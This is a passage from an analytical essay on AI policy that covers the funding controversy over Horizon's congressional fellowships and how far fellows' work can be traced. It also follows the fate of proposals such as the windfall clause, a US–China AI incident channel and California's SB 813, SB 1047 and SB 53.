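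The science policy fellowship programme of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) began in 1973 and is much larger than either of the other two. Scientific and engineering societies, including the one that paid Keeler, pay for many of the AAAS fellows in Congress, while federal agencies pay for most of the fellows they host. An agency that pays for its fellows doesn't have to worry about an outside donor's motives, but it needs enough money in its budget to cover them.

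In Britain, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology takes PhD students for about three months, mostly with funding from public research councils and learned societies. The students write briefings for all of Parliament instead of working for one politician. GovAI's subject matter is closer to Horizon's, but its fellowships mainly train researchers. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) announced that the centre would adapt its programmes to also support careers outside research and policy work.

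### The fight over Horizon's money

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* made Horizon controversial. It reported that Open Philanthropy was using Horizon to fund the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators working on AI legislation with Senate leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to get a licence before working on advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

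Critics objected first to the influence of a single donor's network. Open Philanthropy, whose money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, funded Horizon as well as RAND and CSET, which hosted Horizon fellows. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, complained that the network was so well organised that groups worried about civil rights couldn't compete. She feared that politicians would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy in favour of speculative dangers.

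The second objection was about the funders' financial ties to AI companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a $30 million grant. Raji argued that licensing would protect big companies like these from competition. David Skaggs, who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight went further and said that fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has policy interests.

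Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, tell fellows which offices to join or screen them for belief in long-term AI risks. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson said the organisation had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. He added that regulating the most advanced models would mainly burden companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from his Anthropic investment to charity.

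The replies answer the financial objection better than the one about influence. Moskovitz's promise leaves him little personal reason to want Anthropic to profit, but a donor with no financial interest can still have strong views about policy. Politico found an August 2022 Open Philanthropy document that said the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview.

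Horizon can attract like-minded applicants without screening anyone. Its fellowship is listed under "global catastrophic risks" on effectivealtruism.org, the website of a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic AI risk. Such channels probably affect who applies, but the fellows don't all share the same views. Someone close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some fellows doubt the movement's ideas, and some have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments.

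The charge of secrecy was partly unfair. Lazzaro (2023), summarising Politico's story for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". But Politico had found many of the fellows and their offices on Horizon's own website. It was harder to find out who funded the fellows. Zwetsloot didn't answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

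Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million, or 39 percent. Another 58 percent came through three organisations that run donor-advised funds, accounts that let people give to charity without being named in the filings, so the couple's share could be higher.

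Good Ventures probably provided almost all of Horizon's first-year income. Its grant of $11,837,990 and one of $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund add up to $11,937,990, the figure Grantable gives for Horizon's 2022 revenue. The filings record the larger grant under 2023, but organisations can record the same grant in different years, and an exact match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

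Horizon has since become less dependent on any one gift. At the end of 2024 it had $20 million in assets, enough to cover nearly four years of spending at its rate of $5.2 million a year. According to fundsforNGOs, Horizon says it accepts no money from companies or governments. TechCongress also refuses corporate money, and says in a job advertisement that no funder provides more than a fifth of its budget. Horizon could answer much of the criticism by adopting a similar limit and naming the donors behind its larger gifts.

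### What the rules allow

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 covers federal agencies and legislative bodies such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but it does not list the offices of senators and representatives. Politico and the Washington Examiner nonetheless both name it as the law that lets nonprofits pay fellows in Congress and the executive branch.

Congressional offices that host fellows follow the ethics rules of their own chamber. Under Senate Rule 41, anyone who works full time for a senator on outside pay for more than 90 days in a year must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. The fellow's supervisor must also report who pays the fellow. Under House ethics guidance, a fellow's duties shouldn't benefit the sponsor except by broadening the fellow's knowledge.

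These rules haven't kept fellows away from subjects that interest their sponsors. Keeler worked on broadband, radio spectrum and mobile networks while an engineers' society paid him. Under Stretton's stricter rule, he probably couldn't have done so, and Horizon's AI fellows couldn't work on AI. Congress would then lose the expertise these programmes exist to supply. It would lose much less under Skaggs's proposal to disclose the funding, and disclosure would let a senator or a journalist judge a fellow's advice with the donor in mind.

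The controversy does not seem to have changed the basic arrangement. Horizon was recruiting for Congress again in 2026, with higher salaries than before.

### Following a fellow's work

A fellowship should count as a route from research to policy only if a fellow's work can be traced to a bill, rule or hearing. The best documented example comes from a smaller Stanford programme. Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics & Policy* reports that Liana Keesing, a fellow in 2023, helped organise a hearing that led in part to the PREPARED for AI Act, a Senate bill on how the federal government should buy and use AI. The following summer, another Stanford fellow worked with committee staff to finish the text and get it out of committee. The committee approved the bill, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

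The programme's own account links the two fellows to a hearing and a bill, but not to a law. The programme doesn't claim that either fellow's research supplied the bill's main idea. Committee staff could have organised the hearing and finished the text without the fellows, though perhaps later.

Horizon's influence is harder to prove in the case of Senator Jim Banks, a Republican. He had a Horizon fellow in his office when it worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office on letters about Nvidia's business in China. In 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to certain foreign ones. The Senate added it to its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final law.

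The fellow was in the right office at about the right time, so the claim of influence passes a hoop test. But Banks's office didn't respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill. No draft, memo or unusual phrase links the fellow to the bill, and many senators wanted stricter chip controls without Horizon's influence.

Two other Horizon fellows worked on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other at the Commerce Department's export control bureau. The second, a data scientist, studied whether such controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. Both received offers to stay in government. Their profiles show that they brought expertise to the subject, but don't link their work to a specific rule.

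Staff work rarely leaves a clear record, because a bill carries its sponsors' names and the memos behind it usually stay in the office. Fellows also join work that others have already started. A congressional fellow writing in IEEE-USA InSight compares the job to entering a restaurant kitchen during the dinner rush, with some dishes already in the oven.

The same fellow estimates that only 2 to 3 percent of bills become law. Suppose a fellow contributes usefully to ten bills in a year and each has a 2.5 percent chance of passing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one becomes law is 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22 percent. Most such fellows would do useful work and see none of their bills become law, so the lack of proven cases is only weak evidence against fellowships.

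The effect of fellowships on hearings is easier to trace, though they may deserve little credit. TechCongress's list of results includes helping to organise the 2023 Senate hearing at which Sam Altman testified. ChatGPT was in the news, so senators would surely have found someone else to organise it.

### Who else would have had the desk

Without Horizon, the offices that hosted its fellows might have found experts elsewhere. Senator Mike Rounds had a Horizon fellow for AI in 2023. In January 2025 TechCongress sent him a fellow who worked on AI and science policy, and in 2026 it sent another who worked on AI. Rounds evidently wanted this kind of help and could get it from more than one programme, so losing Horizon might have made little difference to his office.

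But Congress as a whole would still have had fewer technical experts without Horizon, unless TechCongress had expanded to make up for it. TechCongress places about 15 people a year, and there are 535 senators and voting representatives, not counting the committees. A TechCongress fellow who replaced a Horizon fellow in Rounds's office would have been unavailable to another office.

Without a fellow, many offices would probably have had a generalist with less time for AI, or nobody. Companies would still have offered advice. One expert quoted in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* points out that Nvidia employs plenty of people who understand chips, but has a commercial interest in the rules on selling them. A fellow paid by a donor with strong views may be biased too. But a senator can make better use of Nvidia's advice if someone in the office can tell when it is wrong.

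It is also unclear how many fellows would have entered government anyway. People who apply for a policy fellowship already want to work in policy, so a high share of them will do so even if the fellowship has no effect. Suppose 90 of every 100 fellows get policy jobs afterwards, and so do 60 of every 100 applicants who just missed a place. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the fellowship would have added 30 people for every 100 fellows, not 90. The 60 is invented, but Horizon and TechCongress could find the real figure by surveying their rejected finalists.

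Fellows probably do more to help officials use existing ideas than to bring in new ones. The CSET staff who shaped chip policy had spent years on the subject before they joined the White House, where they had enough authority to help design the policy. A typical fellow arrives for a year, takes direction from the host office and may not work on the subject they expected. Victoria Houed hoped to work on consumer protection, but TechCongress placed her in the office of the Speaker of the House, according to *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), a Roll Call column.

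An office that receives a proposal from outside still needs someone who can understand it. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND wrote that he had shared a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staffers. A fellow with a technical background could tell a senator whether such a plan would work and which parts to change. Congress has not passed a licensing law, so the fellows were either less powerful or less united behind licensing than the critics quoted by Politico feared.

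Permanent staff could do the same work as fellows for longer and without an outside donor. A case study of TechCongress from Siegel Family Endowment (2023) concludes that fellowships are a good way to introduce expertise, but are hard to sustain and less efficient than helping fellows into staff jobs. Zwetsloot told Politico he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. The McCourt School's *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship* describes a Georgetown University programme that instead teaches technology to people who already work for Congress, so they don't need a new desk or a second salary.

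## Proposals that stalled, and some that arrived late

A fellow in a senator's office can help with a proposal only if somebody brings it there. According to Jason Green-Lowe, many good AI policy ideas have nobody to do that. In 2025 he published a list of eleven "orphaned" policies that researchers had suggested but nobody was promoting to the people who could adopt them.

### Eleven orphans

Green-Lowe chose policies he thought were good but that, as far as he knew, nobody had worked out in enough detail. For each, he named the missing work, often a document one person could write. He admitted he had left out some good ideas and might have included weak ones.

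| Policy | What he said was missing | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Text for a company's charter | Untouched, though companies have offered other ways to share wealth |
| Antitrust waiver for talks on safety standards | A letter for the Justice Department to sign | Untouched |
| Strict liability for harm caused by AI | A bill for every state | Introduced as a bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act |
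| Visas for AI researchers | A bill or regulation | Untouched; a $100,000 fee on new skilled-worker visas in 2025 went the other way |
| Compulsory insurance | The minimum cover and other terms | Untouched |
| Federal grants for safety research | Amounts and a plan for spending them | Untouched |
| Crisis hotline | A plan for staff, triggers and security | Partly adopted |
| Compute monitoring | Inspectors, penalties and funding | Introduced as a bill, the Chip Security Act, which covers only the location of chips |
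| Ban on lethal autonomous weapons | The text of a treaty or American policy | Untouched; no treaty bans them |
| Industry standards | Companies' promises to follow them, and scorecards | Partly adopted; California makes large developers explain how they use standards |
| Access to models for outside researchers | A minimum that every company would accept | Partly adopted; Anthropic and OpenAI have let in some evaluators |

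The "untouched" rows are the least certain, because a minor bill or a private letter can easily go unnoticed.

Green-Lowe picked these policies because they were unfinished, so the table can't show how often research fails to become policy. When a reader asked why transparency rules weren't on the list, he replied that Congress already had several bills about them. A list of famous successes has the opposite bias, because it leaves out the research that failed.

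### A promise that nobody signed

A company that adopts the windfall clause promises to give away a large part of any profits so extreme that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed the clause in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to the EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) developed it into a commitment for AI companies, and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford published a full report in 2020.

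Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* sets the threshold for windfall profits at around 1 percent of the world's economic output, or about $1.2 trillion a year. That is roughly ten times Apple's annual profit. If a windfall clause took 20 percent of all profit above that threshold, a company that made $2 trillion in profit would give away $160 billion, and one that made $1 trillion would give away nothing.

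The promise costs little to make early, when no company expects to earn that much. It could also make AI development safer, because a company that would have to share enormous profits has less reason to cut corners to earn them. But a company gains little by signing alone, and its rivals have to trust that it will still pay once it is the richest company in the world. A binding charter would make that easier to trust, which is why Green-Lowe wanted somebody to draft one.

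No major AI company is known to have signed. OpenAI came closest with a structure it announced in early 2019, before the paper came out. The structure capped what investors could earn and assigned everything above the cap to OpenAI's nonprofit. In 2025 OpenAI abolished the cap and gave the nonprofit a shareholding instead.

In 2026 sharing AI wealth became a live political issue without the clause. In June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax that AI companies would pay with half their stock. The money could go to dividends and housing, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The same month, Anthropic suggested that the government consider basic income or a public wealth fund if AI caused unprecedented unemployment, according to Fortune (2026). Sam Altman proposed giving 5 percent of OpenAI to a national fund.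 In October Anthropic pledged 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026).

Anthropic's pledge would be worth about $88 billion at the company's value after its first day of trading. Unlike a windfall clause, it doesn't depend on extreme profits, but the share pledged doesn't increase if profits become extreme.

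There is no sign that these plans came from the Oxford report. Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* traces public wealth funds back to nineteenth-century Texas, so politicians had an older model to copy. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026) gives a more immediate motive for Altman's offer, which was to improve relations with the Trump administration.

### A hotline before a plan

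In 2024 Lawfare and Brookings published a call for an "AI incidents hotline", modelled on the Cold War line between Washington and Moscow. Green-Lowe liked the idea but found no detailed plan for it. He wanted to know who would answer, which incidents would justify a call, and how the operators would recognise a deepfake.

On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the Americans write "super intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI". Neither statement explains how the channel would work.

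VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* sets out what officials still have to decide. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need a way to make its companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and would probably need technical staff. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

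The proposals could have influenced the agreement, since they came out two years earlier. Brookings had held unofficial talks on AI and security with Tsinghua University in Beijing since 2019, which gave researchers a private way to reach people close to both governments. But no public document connects the proposals or the talks to the agreement. The similarity between the proposals and the agreement is weak evidence of influence, because anyone who remembers the Cold War could think of a hotline.

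The attack on Hugging Face that July is a more likely cause, since officials could easily imagine AI agents doing the same thing across a border. Even so, Trump's ambitions were modest. Before the summit, he said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Chris McGuire, who had helped design the chip controls, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations allowed.

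The two governments accepted the idea when, as far as is known, no one had yet written the plan that Green-Lowe wanted. Officials would have found details on staff and triggers useful that autumn, so in this case extra desk work might have helped more than extra lobbying.

### How much of regulatory markets survived

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed that governments set safety goals and let private regulators work out how to meet them. Jack Clark was then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield was a law professor in Toronto. They used commercial drones as their example because an attacker can fool a drone's vision system with altered images. A government would decide how safe drones had to be and license several private regulators, and every drone company would have to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods,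 and the government would monitor their results.

This differs from self-regulation because the government chooses the goals. Clark and Hadfield took seriously the danger that private regulators would be lenient with paying customers. They discussed the credit rating agencies, which had rated risky mortgage investments as safe before the 2008 financial crisis, and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX.

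Hadfield kept promoting the idea, including at an April 2024 workshop that Sandhu describes in *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* Dean Ball, later a White House adviser on AI, argued for a related system he called private governance. The nonprofit Fathom turned the idea into model legislation, according to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, and then sponsored California's SB 813. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Private Governance* presents the bill as the proposal of Hadfield and Fathom's Andrew Freedman.

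Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, more than six and a half years after the paper appeared. The middle column below is based on the earlier versions of the bill collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), and the last column is based on the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

| Subject | Clark and Hadfield | Early version of SB 813 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do developers have to take part? | Yes | No | No |
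| Who decides what is safe enough? | The government | The attorney general approves private regulators' plans for keeping risk acceptable | Nobody; a state agency only sets criteria for the assessors |
| What do the private bodies do? | Regulate companies | Certify models, and withdraw certificates | Assess risks |
| What does a developer gain? | Permission to operate | A court presumes that it took reasonable care | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit |
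| Who oversees the private bodies? | The government | The attorney general | A state agency, which can suspend them |

California kept the licensed private experts but dropped the two features that gave the system its force. Developers don't have to hire an expert, and the state doesn't set a level of safety for them to reach. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is therefore misleading.

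Fathom had given up on making its system mandatory before the bill reached its final form, since it describes the system as voluntary. Legislators then removed the legal protection meant to attract developers. They also dropped a seven-member safety commission after the California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't know enough about every use of AI. The Senate had passed an earlier version 31 to 7, and it accepted the final one 37 to 0.

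LawAI, which studies AI law, thinks the whole approach is flawed because developers choose and pay the firms that judge them, a problem Clark and Hadfield had recognised. SB 813 forbids payments that depend on the result, but an assessor that hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. LawAI would make developers buy liability insurance, so that an insurer that misjudged the risk would lose money. This is a better incentive for ordinary accidents, but it works less well for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurer. It also raises again the question of how much cover to require, which Green-Lowe's group never managed to answer.

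Some of what California removed may return. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that nine days after signing the law, Newsom ordered officials to carry it out faster and to study placing assessors inside AI companies. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors, which is closer to the 2020 paper than anything in SB 813.

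Researchers deserve much of the credit for the form of SB 813, but probably less for its passage. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, published by his office, Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, credited the governor's expert panel on AI and pointed to alarming news from the same week.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, with the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm among its sponsors. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general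 could have sued them.

Both houses passed the bill that August. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it, while Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a "false sense of security".

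His stated reason can't be the whole explanation, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also applies mainly to the largest developers but requires less of them.

Wiener reused much of the vetoed SB 1047 in SB 53. The new bill kept the published safety plan, whistleblower protections, incident reporting (usually within 15 days) and the plan for a public computing cluster. It left out the shutdown requirement, the audits and the ban on releasing dangerous models. Between the two bills, Newsom's expert panel gave him recommendations that he could support without contradicting his veto.

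### What the adopted ideas had

Five things might explain why some ideas succeed: draft legal text, an office ready to take charge, a champion, a low cost to industry and a policy window. An idea that succeeded without one of these would show that the factor isn't essential, and an idea that failed despite having it would show that it isn't enough by itself.

| Factor | Succeeded without it | Had it but failed |
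|---|---|---|
| Draft legal text | The US–China channel | SB 1047 |
| An office ready to take charge | Britain's taskforce, which ministers built from scratch | The antitrust waiver, which a single official could sign |
| A champion | The US–China channel, as far as is known | SB 1047 |
| Low cost to industry | Chip export controls | The windfall clause |
| A policy window | Chip export controls, which Biden approved before any crisis | A licensing bill from the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) |

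Green-Lowe advises drafting real laws, and CAIP, the lobbying group he ran, did so. It wrote a full bill to license advanced AI and held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, while interest in ChatGPT was high, but Congress didn't adopt the bill. The drafting did reveal practical problems that a literature review would have missed, because staff kept asking which department would run the new office, and CAIP learned that NIST, the standards agency, didn't want to enforce anything. CAIP concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office, as Senator Mitt Romney also proposed in December 2024.

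The opportunity to pass a law may also end before a bill is ready. Whittlestone points out that the series of meetings Britain began as the "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023 had become the "AI Action Summit" by early 2025.

A better predictor may be whether somebody with the power to decide already wanted what the proposal offered. Jake Sullivan wanted a lead over China, Rishi Sunak wanted a role for Britain, and Newsom wanted an AI law that the industry could tolerate. No chief executive had a comparable reason to sign a windfall clause, even though signing would have cost nothing for years. This explanation is easy to fit to the facts afterwards, because once a proposal is adopted, it looks as if the decision-maker already wanted what it offered. Researchers could test the explanation by asking officials what they want before writing the next proposal.

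### Should most proposals fail?

One reader of the catalogue told Green-Lowe that the field ought to propose far more policies than it drafts. A few policies probably do most of the good, and some that look promising turn out to be impractical or harmful. He thought visas for researchers might help spies, insurance might make companies careless, and industry standards could create false confidence. The windfall clause seemed good to him but not urgent. He was most confident in the antitrust waiver, the hotline and compute monitoring.

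Green-Lowe agreed that some filtering is right. He didn't mind five or ten ideas for every draft, but he objected to spending five or ten times as many hours on ideas as on drafting. The two ratios are easy to confuse. If an idea takes one week and a draft takes ten weeks, a field that produces 100 ideas and ten drafts spends as much time on drafting as on ideas.

He also complained that no organisation was comparing the ideas, choosing the best and writing them up as bills. That affects how to judge the proposals that failed. The process has worked if someone studies a visa proposal and rejects it because of espionage. But the failure of the antitrust waiver is no evidence that it was a bad idea if nobody ever looked at it.

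To find a meaningful success rate, an investigator would have to choose the proposals before looking at what happened to them. They could list every recommendation the main research groups published between 2020 and 2022 that was specific enough to carry out, then check each one five years later. They would also need a rule for partial successes such as SB 813.

One congressional fellow estimates that only about 2 to 3 percent of bills in Congress become law, even though a bill already has a text and a sponsor. Research proposals start at an earlier stage, so a similar success rate would be evidence against the criticism that research too rarely leads to action. A rate well below 1 percent would support that criticism, especially if most of the failed proposals had never reached an official. A rate near 100 percent would also be a concern, because it would suggest that researchers were recommending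 what governments already planned to do.

The sample would have to be large, because if 3 percent of proposals succeed, a list of 50 would contain no successes about 22 percent of the time (0.97^50). A simple count would give a minor reporting rule the same weight as the chip export controls, so the investigator should also judge how much each adopted proposal mattered.
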